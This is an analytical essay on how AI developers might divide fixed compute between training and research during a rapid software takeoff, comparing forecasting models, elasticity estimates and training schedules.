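Here $C$ is the world's effective compute, $D$ is the part that goes to training, and $C_{I,i}$ is the part that runs AI on task $i$. $C_T$ is the size of the largest training run, which increases by $D$. An imaginary planner chooses $D$, investment and the assignment of workers to maximise the discounted value of all future consumption.

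This goal gives "optimal" a definite meaning without a deadline, but it makes the model less realistic because one benevolent planner replaces competing companies. A company in a race might well train successor models sooner or more often than the planner would.

The planner in *GATE* chooses between training a better model and getting more work from the current one. A larger training run lets AI do new tasks and reduces the computation needed for difficult ones, while using chips to run models supplies more "digital workers" immediately. Increasing run-time computation ten- to a hundredfold can substitute for about a tenfold increase in training computation. This substitution works only up to a few orders of magnitude, after which a larger training run is necessary. A planner who never trained would therefore reach a limit on what the AI could do, which is a reason to train that the plain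 growth law lacks.

However, this model represents software research only as spending, so neither AI researchers nor their experiments take chips from training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the model as though experiment and researcher compute were among its research inputs, but the equation for software progress contains only spending and the current level of software. Faster research makes all the world's chips more effective, and the planner divides the resulting effective compute between training and everyday work. The result is therefore of little use for deciding how an AI developer should divide a fixed stock of chips between training and research.

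On the timing of improvements, though, *GATE* is more realistic than the others. A software gain immediately reduces the compute needed to run existing models, but it makes only new training more productive, not the training already done. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year on a fixed number of training chips, then suddenly doubles and stays at that level. By the equation above, the largest run takes about five and a half months to double. In the Full Takeoff Model, it would double at the next time step.

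### Continuous training on fixed hardware

*GATE* treats training as continuous rather than as a series of separate runs, partly to make the planner's problem solvable. Compute flows into the largest run without interruption, and the model in use improves smoothly. The paper justifies this simplification mainly by arguing that training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent spending makes up most of the total and the exact timing of runs hardly matters. It also argues that real training is already close to continuous, since developers update models after release and use early versions while training goes on.

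With fixed hardware, the physical training budget stops growing. Recent training still counts for more than old training, because better software gets more effective compute out of the same chips, but the difference is smaller than when hardware grows too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth and the yearly tripling of software efficiency both continued, the last year would account for 93 percent of all effective training compute to date. With software growth alone, it would account for 67 percent. If software stopped improving too, the equation would describe a single endless training run, and the last of ten years would account for 10 percent.

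An accelerating software feedback loop reverses this. The illustrative figures below compare three growth rates over a three-month run.

| Effective compute spent on training | Part of the total spent in the last three months | Growth during those three months |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 13.5-fold a year (chips 4.5-fold, software threefold) | 48% | 1.9-fold |
| Grows threefold a year (fixed chips) | 24% | 1.3-fold |
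| Doubles every month (fixed chips) | 88% | 8-fold |

If software doubles every month, recent spending dominates more than it ever has, even on fixed chips. The premise of the main argument therefore holds in the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a modeller who can ignore old training runs still has to account for the wait for a new one. The last column shows how far training moves ahead while the developer keeps using the same model for three months. Faster software growth widens that gap, just as it makes recent spending more dominant.

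Ignoring the wait is a minor error in *GATE*, which simulates decades of economic growth, so a delay of a few months makes little difference. But a software explosion might last a year, and a few months would be a large part of it.

The argument from how developers train AI models is stronger because it doesn't depend on hardware growth. Training is nearly continuous if developers can add most improvements to a model already in use, but not if the important improvements require training a new model from scratch.

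### The seven models compared

"Training", "researchers" and "experiments" in this table mean the chip-time for each.

| Model | Compute in the equations | How the model sets the split | Must a new model be trained before an improvement counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | One research input, no training | Leaves it out | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | One research input, no training | Leaves it out | No |
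| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson | Training, researchers, experiments and the wider economy | Assumes paths for the shares, with caps | No |
| AI Futures Model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Training, researchers, experiments | Assumes shares of a growing supply | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training, researchers, experiments | Holds each constant in the main model | No |
| Tadepalli | Researchers only | Divides chips among research tasks to maximise research output | No |
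| *GATE* | Training and running AI in the economy; research uses money | Maximises the discounted value of consumption | For capability, yes, through continuous training; for running costs, no |

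## Dividing research compute between AI researchers and their experiments

The amount of research lost to a training run depends on what its chips would otherwise have been used for. Little is lost if they would have run AI researchers that spend most of their time waiting for test results, but most of the research could be lost if they would have run the tests.

Before a training run begins, a well-run developer will already have moved chips between AI researchers and their experiments until one more chip would be equally valuable in either use. A small training run therefore gives up the same research value whichever use its chips come from.

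### How the best split changes

The best split shifts as AI researchers become more efficient. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution between research work and experiments, written σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, a buyer looking for the cheapest mix uses about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels. At σ = 1 the buyer always spends the same fraction of the budget on each. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. (Tadepalli's σ, in the previous section, was between research tasks and did not involve experiments.)

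The following derivation is an illustration. It uses the standard formula with a constant σ, where $R$ is research input, $E$ and $K$ are experiment and researcher compute, $q$ is the research work that one researcher chip produces, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1:

$$R = \left[a\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)(qK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Let researchers become $q$ times more efficient, starting from $q = 1$. A given amount of research work then needs only $1/q$ as many chips. Because work has become $q$ times cheaper relative to experiments, the developer wants $q^{\sigma}$ times as much of it per experiment. That takes $q^{\sigma}/q$ times as many researcher chips per experiment chip, so the best ratio of experiment to researcher compute changes by

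$$\frac{(E/K)_{\text{new}}}{(E/K)_{\text{old}}} = q^{\,1-\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold gain in researcher efficiency raises the best ratio of experiment compute to researcher compute tenfold. A developer that had split a million research chips evenly would now do best with about 909,000 for experiments and 91,000 for researchers. With equal weights, research input rises 3.3-fold if the developer moves the chips and doubles if it keeps the even split. At σ = 1, the best split doesn't change. At σ = 2, the ratio falls a hundredfold because the more efficient researchers can do much of what experiments did.

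Experiments can become more efficient too, for instance if better research taste makes each one more informative. If each experiment chip becomes $x$ times as productive, the ratio changes by a factor of $(q/x)^{1-\sigma}$, so only the relative gain $q/x$ matters.

The same formula helps interpret the AI Futures developer's consistency test, in which one experiment chip should replace one researcher chip. If σ = 0.5 and a company keeps its chips evenly split after the hundredfold gain, a hundredth of an experiment chip can replace one researcher chip, so this split fails the test. Constant shares can pass throughout a takeoff only if σ is 1 or both inputs improve at the same rate. Shares that change along an assumed path would pass only if they happened to match the best split. This supports the developer's bet that the AI Futures Model fails the test.

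### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that AI did no research labour before 2025, so their σ describes substitution between research compute and human staff.

When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for fixed differences between companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it.

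They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs close in size to the company's largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make staff and experiments perfect complements.

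The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on something, they are substituting towards it if its price is falling, but a rising price suggests that they can't do without it.

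| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices recalculated | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results in the last row as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. In an online discussion, Whitfill described a correction for better algorithms, which get more out of each chip and so made the price of useful compute fall faster than the price of chips. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, Whitfill got the same σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so 1 is still within the margin of error. The correction doesn't affect the near-frontier version, because better algorithms increase the effective size of the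 experiment and of the frontier model by the same factor.

Whitfill and Wu also note evidence that the raw-compute version is wrong. If it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but σ drops from 2.58 to about zero.

The near-frontier estimate has a serious problem of its own. Lacking direct data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The paper doesn't show this, but under that assumption training compute appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out of the estimate of σ. The estimate then depends only on whether companies with the same training compute had fewer staff when wages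 were relatively high. They didn't, so σ came out near zero without any independent data on experiments.

The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024. σ would be unaffected if the ratio was wrong but constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". Tadepalli reads those findings as consistent with anything from perfect complements to substitutes. The 2026 paper adds that nobody has established whether larger training runs require larger experiments. It also suggests a cheaper version of its proposed experiment with randomly assigned staff and compute, using AI labour instead of human labour. That version would be more informative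 for dividing chips, because it would measure how AI researchers substitute for experiments.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks how much a company would lose if it had less research labour. It imagines three companies, each with 10 million H100-years of total chip-time.

- NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and works for a year.
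- SlowCorp has 800, none better than the median at a current frontier company, and works for a week.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the world's best hundred, and works for 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people.

The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. It argues that if losing that much labour makes research ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it roughly ten times faster or more. Its best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

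The inference depends on σ. Suppose σ is 0.5 and labour and experiments matter equally at NormalCorp. By the formula above, cutting labour to a nineteenth makes research ten times slower, but unlimited labour only doubles its speed. The post illustrates this objection with a wheat farm, which would do much worse with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. It replies that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. If research worked only within a narrow range of labour-to-compute ratios, it should have left that range long ago.

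A commenter replied that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, and their number did not grow in that way. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point, so the thought experiment can't resolve it.

Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but would use methods developed for a very different ratio. A company that had always had so many chips per person would have automated much more of its experimentation. Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage therefore comes from poor adaptation, so the opposite change in ratio wouldn't give AutomatedCorp an equal advantage.

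AutomatedCorp uses one-fifth of its research compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments, a ratio of four to one in favor of experiments. In AI 2027, the late-2027 shares are 35 percent for experiments and 6 percent for researchers, a ratio of almost six to one. Neither ratio comes from a calculation of the best split. Four to one is best if 1 percent more experiments adds four times as much progress as 1 percent more researchers. But the post's parallel-research exponent of 0.3 would then imply an exponent of 1.2 for experiments, so doubling the experiments would more than double the pace of progress. That seems too high, so either a fifth of the compute is too little for researchers, or an extra researcher adds much less than 0.3 implies once a company has 200,000 of them. The second explanation is plausible because 0.3 is an average over a range that starts at 4,000 researchers.

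### How tight the bottleneck is

Even if researchers and experiments are complements, the shortage of experiments may not matter for a long time. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited research labour and fixed compute, assuming that both matter equally today. The maximum is 2 times today's pace if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, about 6 times at 0.7 (an estimate for American manufacturing), and 32 times at 0.83. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

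The same formula gives a maximum of about 270 times for Whitfill's corrected σ estimate of 0.89. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the maximum drops to about 27. Small differences in σ or in the weights therefore matter more than whether σ is below 1.

Whether research can keep accelerating indefinitely depends on whether σ is above, at or below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software gains multiply AI researchers but not experiments. If σ is above 1, fully automated research accelerates when the returns to research effort, $r$, exceed 1, as in the simple growth law. If σ is 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress eventually slows unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses σ = 1 and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves about one-third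 for labour. Its growth rates imply an $r$ of about 0.96, and multiplying that by labour's weight gives about 0.32, well below 1.

Davidson objects that the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If software gains multiply researchers and experiments by the same factor, research input again grows in proportion to software efficiency, and the threshold returns to $r = 1$ for any value of σ.

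That argument fails if experiments have to stay close in size to the newest model, because the developer uses the same efficiency gains to make that model more capable. Davidson gives a historical reason to doubt that they have to. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This evidence is suggestive, but the number of researchers also grew, which could have made up for the shortage. Whitfill and Wu can't test Davidson's argument with their data because they assume that each company's number of experiments stayed constant.

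### Research that needs fewer chips

The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labour could probably get much more out of that compute through better experimental design, smaller experiments and better choices of project. AI labour could also shift to work that doesn't require large experiments, such as scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). The researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

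Davidson adds that developers need only one productive route to better AI. If architecture research runs short of chips but scaffolding doesn't, AI researchers can move to scaffolding. The relevant σ is then that of the kind of research that makes the best use of abundant labour, and an average over past research would underestimate it.

How much this helps depends on whether the important improvements can be found with little compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) reports that the algorithmic changes that most improve capabilities at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. A commenter on the slow-corporations post asked whether thousands of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models. Models that small may be unable to learn those skills, in which case researchers would learn nothing from the experiments.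 Another commenter, without inside knowledge of any company, guessed that companies usually test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the compute of the final run.

A developer could also make its frontier model smaller. One proposal in the discussion under the post is for AutomatedCorp to aim for a training run of about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the largest run it could do. It could then run many experiments near that size, but would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much faster research would go at the smaller scale, which nobody has measured.

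σ is more likely below 1 than above. The main evidence for a high σ is the 2.58 estimate, which falls to 0.89 with corrected compute prices. The interviews also suggest that experiments are the scarce input. But the value is very uncertain, and research that needs less compute could keep the shortage mild for some time.

### Which chips a training run should take

For example, the developer with a million chips might use all of them for research until a training run takes 400,000. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the loss of research input during the run depends on how many of those chips come from the AI researchers and how many from their experiments.

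| Source of the 400,000 chips | Even split, before the efficiency gain | Even split, after a hundredfold gain | Best split, after a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 67% | 80% | 42% |
| Researchers only | 67% | 4% | Not enough researcher chips |
| Both in proportion | 40% | 40% | 40% |

After the hundredfold gain, a developer that still divides its chips evenly has far more researchers than its experiments can keep busy. At σ = 0.5, taking the run's chips from researchers cuts research input by 4 percent, while taking them from experiments cuts it by 80 percent. With a parallel-research exponent of 0.5, software progress slows by about 2 percent if the chips come from researchers and 55 percent if they come from experiments. The gap is much smaller if σ is closer to 1. After the gain, the last experiment chip adds as much research input as 100 researcher chips at σ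 = 0.5, but only as much as 1.8 at σ = 0.89.

This developer could even start the run, divide the remaining 600,000 chips in the best ratio, and do as much research as before. But without the run, the same rebalancing would have raised research input by 67 percent. Once the split is right, there are no surplus researchers to displace, so the run reduces research input by at least 40 percent.

Hardware can prevent a developer from dividing its compute in the best way. Chips designed for inference are better suited to running AI researchers than to training, while a large training run needs closely connected chips, which near-frontier experiments also use. A developer with many idle AI researchers might therefore still have to take chips for the run from experiments.

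If experiments must be run near frontier scale to be useful, a larger successor also increases the compute each one needs. A developer that doubles its training compute and halves its experiment compute can then run only a quarter as many experiments, because each one needs twice as much compute.

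## Pausing research to retrain, or training alongside it

A developer that has decided how much chip-time to use for training still has to decide when to use it. It can stop all research and put every chip into a short run, or train on a small part of its chips for months while research continues on the rest. Both options can use the same chip-time, but they differ in how much research gets done and in the age of the new model's training recipe, meaning its algorithms, architecture, data and settings.

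The recipe's age matters because developers settle most of the recipe before a run begins. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) treat it as "more or less fixed" from the start. Most of what researchers discover after that has to wait for the next model.

### A single deadline

To have the best possible model on a given date, as one of the modellers behind the AI Futures Model pointed out, a company should do all its research first and all its training last. The moment to switch follows from a short calculation. Suppose software efficiency grows at a continuous rate $g$ while every chip does research, and the run starts at time $t$ and has to end at $T$ (a date here, not training compute). The run's effective compute is then proportional to

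$$e^{gt}(T-t).$$

The first factor is the efficiency of the methods available at the start, and the second is the time left to train. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$e^{gt}\,[\,g(T-t)-1\,]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T-t=\frac{1}{g}.$$

The final run lasts $1/g$, no matter how far away the deadline is. When more time than that remains, delaying the run for another day of research improves the methods by a larger percentage than it shortens the run. Sevilla and colleagues derived the same rule for a developer waiting for cheaper hardware.

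If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the final run should last about 5.2 months. If efficiency doubles every month, the run should last 1.4 months. Missing the optimum loses a fairly small share of effective compute. A run half the optimal length ends with 18 percent less, and one twice the optimal length ends with 26 percent less.

All compute switches from research to training when the run starts, because research done after that can't help the model being trained and, with only one deadline to meet, nobody will use it later.

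That is also the weakness of the result. Sevilla and colleagues answer the modeller's objection that such deadlines are unnatural. They argue that if many companies start runs at different times, the one with the largest model in any quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length, whether or not it was aiming for a date. Competition can also impose something like a deadline on a single company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

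But the reply assumes that methods keep improving while a company trains, which is true if progress comes from the whole industry but not if the company relies on its own research and has just stopped it. Suppose a developer faces a new deadline every five months and can raise efficiency tenfold a year. The best length for its final run is 5.2 months, longer than the whole period, so under the rule it would always start training immediately. It would never do any research, and its tenth model would use the same methods as its first. The rule is based on a single deadline, so it leaves out the value of research for later models.

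### Repeated rounds

The following comparison is hypothetical, and no published work makes the same one. Two developers have the same number of chips, release a new model every five months and spend a fifth of their chip-time on training ($s = 0.2$). The alternating developer uses all its chips for research for four months, then uses them all for training for one. The overlapping developer trains on a fifth of its chips for the full five months and does research on the rest. Both training runs use the same chip-time, and each developer's efficiency would rise tenfold a year if all its chips did research all the time.

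The overlapping developer gets more research done. With 80 percent of its chips, it works at $0.8^{\lambda}$ of full speed all the time, where $\lambda$ is the parallel-research exponent. The alternating developer works at full speed for 80 percent of the time. The ratio of their research is

$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s)^{\lambda}} = (1-s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 0.894, so alternating loses about 11 percent of the research in each round. Alternating fits the same chip-time for researchers and experiments into fewer months, so more of the work is duplicated.

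In return, the alternating developer trains on fresher methods. Its run starts when the round's research is finished, so the new model embodies everything the developer knows. The overlapping run starts on the first day of the round, and by the time the model is ready the developer has five months of discoveries that the model doesn't use. After $n$ rounds, one model embodies $n$ rounds of research and the other $n-1$ slightly larger ones. Overlapping produces the better model once

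$$n-1 > n(1-s)^{1-\lambda}, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{1}{1-(1-s)^{1-\lambda}} \approx 9.5.$$

The alternating developer therefore has the better model for nine rounds, or almost four years. Its first model uses methods 2.2 times as efficient as its rival's. After nine rounds the gap has nearly closed, with a 1,000-fold gain for the alternating developer and a 960-fold gain for the overlapping developer. After ten rounds the overlapping developer leads, with a 2,260-fold gain compared with 2,150-fold.

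How fast efficiency grows makes no difference to the date of the crossover, and neither does how quickly ideas get harder to find, because both developers work through the same ideas and the only question is who has got further. The training share and $\lambda$ matter a great deal. This table gives the number of rounds for which alternating keeps the better model:

| Share of chip-time in training | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
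|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 19 | 32 |
| 20% | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 40% | 3 | 4 | 7 |

At $\lambda = 1$, crowding causes no loss and overlapping never catches up. A year-long software explosion would contain only two or three five-month rounds, so in every case in the table it would end before overlapping produced a better model.

### When better models do the research

So far we have assumed that the new models have no effect on research. If they also do the research, training them with a more recent recipe makes them better researchers throughout the next round.

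The growth law can represent this if it separates what the developer knows from what its current model embodies. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the newest methods, $M$ the efficiency of the methods in the model now in use, and $u$ the fraction of chips doing research. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,u^{\lambda}M^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda = \beta = 0.5$, the returns to research effort, $r$, are at the threshold of 1. $M$ stays constant within a round, so $\sqrt{A}$ grows linearly. The alternating developer starts every round with $M$ equal to $A$, so four months of research multiply $\sqrt{A}$ by 1.38 and $A$ by 1.91.

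The overlapping developer's researchers are older. The model at work in round $n$ finished training at the end of round $n-1$, on a recipe from the end of round $n-2$, which gives

$$\sqrt{A_n} = \sqrt{A_{n-1}} + 0.43\sqrt{A_{n-2}}.$$

This settles into growth by a factor of 1.32 per round in $\sqrt{A}$, or 1.75 in $A$. Feedback reverses the long-run result. The overlapping developer still loses less of its research to duplicated work, but its researchers lag its own discoveries by so much that it falls further behind each round.

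The delay does more harm when software improves faster. If efficiency would double every month with all chips on research, alternating multiplies it by 5.7 per round and overlapping by 3.4. A larger training share favors overlapping, because it lengthens the pause. With 40 percent of chip-time in training and tenfold yearly gains, the two schedules tie at $\lambda = 0.5$, and overlapping does better at $\lambda = 0.3$.

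Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which gives some idea of how much newer AI researchers speed up progress. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. They describe the effect as small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, but the delay is still more than twice as long as the wait. A slow training run also leaves older models doing the research, so the result supports the direction of the illustration. It doesn't support the illustration's numbers, because the simulation didn't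 compare training schedules.

### Limits on a complete pause

Alternating requires that a training run on five times as many chips finish in a fifth of the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it shortens training runs, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if training doesn't spread well over extra chips. It probably won't spread perfectly, because each update to the weights can't start until the one before is finished. Past some point, adding chips only increases the data processed per update, and the model learns less from the extra data. The chips also have to be closely connected, so a run can't use all of them if they are in separate clusters.

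Suppose each chip does only 70 percent as much useful training in the all-chip run. The run then takes 1.4 months instead of one, which leaves 3.6 months for research. Without feedback, the alternating developer then has the better model for four rounds instead of nine.

Specialised chips can cause the same loss. If 30 percent of the stock can run AI researchers but can't train, the training run takes 1.4 months on the remaining chips. The AI researchers can keep working meanwhile, but the run occupies every chip that could do their experiments. If research work and experiments are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the previous section's example, researchers produce nothing without experiments. In practice they could still write code and plan the next experiments, so the loss would be a little smaller.

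Some experiments need calendar time, however many chips a developer has. A test of whether a model keeps improving over a three-week run takes three weeks, and the next test may depend on its result. This lowers $\lambda$ in the growth law. In the extreme case, where only calendar time counts and $\lambda$ is zero, alternating does exactly 80 percent as much research as overlapping, and overlapping catches up after five rounds. Pausing needn't ruin experiments under way, since developers can save a half-trained model and resume training it later.

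People are harder to put on hold. Human researchers have no chips for their experiments during the run, and training specialists have less to do between runs. Staff can move between kinds of work, as some did when Anthropic recently delayed a training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company reassigned more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects focused on alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend). That was a single deliberate move for safety, and switching back and forth every few months would probably waste more time. The problem shrinks as AI does more of the research, because idle copies of a model don't need salaries.

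Failures are common in large runs. Sevilla and colleagues mention Meta's logbook for its OPT language model, in which the team reported that it couldn't train for more than a day or two at a stretch on 128 machines because so much broke. If faults occur at a constant rate per chip-hour, both schedules have the same number. But each fault stops the whole run until someone repairs it, which idles five times as many chips in the all-chip run.

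If a bug ruins a training run halfway through and the developer has to start again, the alternating developer loses half a month of research on all its chips, an eighth of the research it does in a round. The overlapping developer loses almost no research, but its next model arrives two and a half months late, or later if nobody notices the bug right away. Both waste the same amount of chip-time, but the alternating developer's next model is delayed by only half a month, which is an advantage when a better model is urgently needed for research.

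Events outside a training run can also interrupt it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. A developer that had put all its chips into training would then have to find other work for all of them. That may not take long. When OpenAI withdrew chips from its Astra models in August, its other projects took up most of them within a week.

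The assumption that most favours alternating is that the recipe stays the same for the whole run. Developers can apply some improvements midway, especially in post-training, which comes last. Only the overlapping developer benefits from this, because the alternating one makes no discoveries while it trains. In the case most favourable to overlapping, every new method goes into the run on the day researchers find it, and each chip-hour counts at that day's efficiency. The overlapping model is then about half a round behind instead of a full one, and without feedback, alternating leads for four rounds instead of nine.

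### Schedules in between

A developer can also choose a schedule between the two extremes, such as training on half its chips for two months of every five while doing research on the other half. This table compares four schedules that use the same training chip-time, again with $s = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The middle columns give the software efficiency of the newest model's recipe, relative to the start, when models don't help with research. The last column gives the gain in efficiency per round when models do help.

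| Training in each five-month round | Research done, relative to never training | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Gain per round with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips for 1 month | 80% | 2.2 | 46 | 2,150 | 1.91 |
| 80% of chips for 1¼ months | 86% | 2.1 | 56 | 3,500 | 1.95 |
| Half the chips for 2 months | 88% | 1.8 | 53 | 3,640 | 1.92 |
| 20% of chips for 5 months | 89% | 1.0 | 31 | 2,260 | 1.75 |

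The compromises do better than both extremes over five rounds or more. Keeping a few chips in research during the run preserves a surprising amount of progress, because the first chips contribute far more than the last. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a fifth of the chips give 45 percent of full research speed. Near the other extreme, shortening a five-month run to two months makes the recipe much more current and sacrifices hardly any research.

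The switch from research to training in the single-deadline result also becomes gradual if developers can add new methods during a run. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and chip-hours again counted at the efficiency on the day they are used, the best plan is to start moving chips to training when $\pi/(2g)$ remains, which is 8.2 months before the deadline at tenfold yearly gains. The research share then falls smoothly to about 30 percent with 5.2 months to go, when the simple rule would have stopped all research, and reaches zero at the deadline. This plan yields 13 percent more effective compute than the sudden switch, so developers lose little by following the simple rule.

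A complete pause is therefore best in fairly few cases. It is the best choice when only the next model matters, as in a race to meet a deadline, and slightly better than the alternatives when models do the research and software is doubling every month. In both cases, the run must be able to use every chip well, and its recipe must be one that can't change midway. A complete pause does worse than steady overlap when training needs a large share of the chip-time and crowded research is unproductive, or when the run uses extra chips inefficiently and several more rounds will follow. In other cases, a concentrated run that leaves some chips in research does better than both.

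### What companies do

No company has published a schedule of this kind. The available figures suggest that companies train frontier models in concentrated runs while research continues. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months and that a company's frontier models come one to two years apart. If such a run takes 40 percent of the chips, as Dean pictured for OpenAI in 2024, it uses 5 to 10 percent of all chip-time between models, roughly in line with Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI.

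At $\lambda = 0.5$, one such run a year reduces the year's research by about 5.6 percent. Spreading the same training evenly over the year would reduce it by 5.1 percent, but the recipe would be a year old on release instead of three months old. A complete pause would reduce it by 10 percent. Companies therefore seem to be close to the best schedule in this illustration, although this may be because only some of their chips were connected well enough for a large run.

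Forecasters have used both extreme schedules, sometimes in the same work. Forethought's report on retraining treats improving the software and retraining the model as consecutive steps in its theoretical analysis, though it acknowledges that they would overlap in reality. Its spreadsheet model instead splits compute evenly between research and continual retraining.

Anthropic provides the clearest recent example of a company delaying a training run. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that the delay applies to that model's pretraining, not to all research and development. A later run can also use newer methods, though that was not the reason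 for the delay.

The faster research proceeds, the more of the lost time it recovers. If efficiency kept rising tenfold a year, six weeks of research would make the training methods 1.3 times as efficient, and a run planned for three months could reach the same effective compute in 2.3 months. The model would then arrive about three weeks late instead of six. Anthropic probably recovers less, because the staff it moved to alignment include people who would have been improving those methods.

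## How often to retrain

The schedules compared so far all produced a new model every five months, but the developer also has to choose that interval. Each retraining takes chips from research, so frequent retraining leaves less time for it. But if the developer retrains rarely, the research is done by an outdated model that falls further behind the newest methods until the next run.

### A rule for the interval

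The rule derived here is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose each training run uses every chip for a time $c$, as in the alternating schedule, and the developer starts using a new model once every period $P$. The developer then loses a fraction $c/P$ of its research time to training.

The other cost depends on how fast the methods improve. If software efficiency grows at a continuous rate $g$, the model in use starts level with the newest methods and ends the interval about $gP$ behind them, so on average it is $gP/2$ behind. Let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of research speed with respect to model quality, so that a model built with methods 1 percent less efficient does research ε percent more slowly. The total loss is roughly

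$$\frac{c}{P}+\frac{\varepsilon gP}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives the best interval:

$$P=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\varepsilon g}}.$$

At that interval, the two losses are equal. Retraining twice as often or half as often raises their total by only a quarter.

With $c$ at a fiftieth of a year, or about a week, and ε at 1, the developer should retrain every 1.6 months and spend 15 percent of its chip-time on training if efficiency rises tenfold a year. If efficiency doubles every month, the developer should retrain every 25 days and spend 29 percent. Faster progress shortens the interval less than proportionally, by a factor of 1.9 when progress is 3.6 times as fast. The training share rises because each run still takes about a week.

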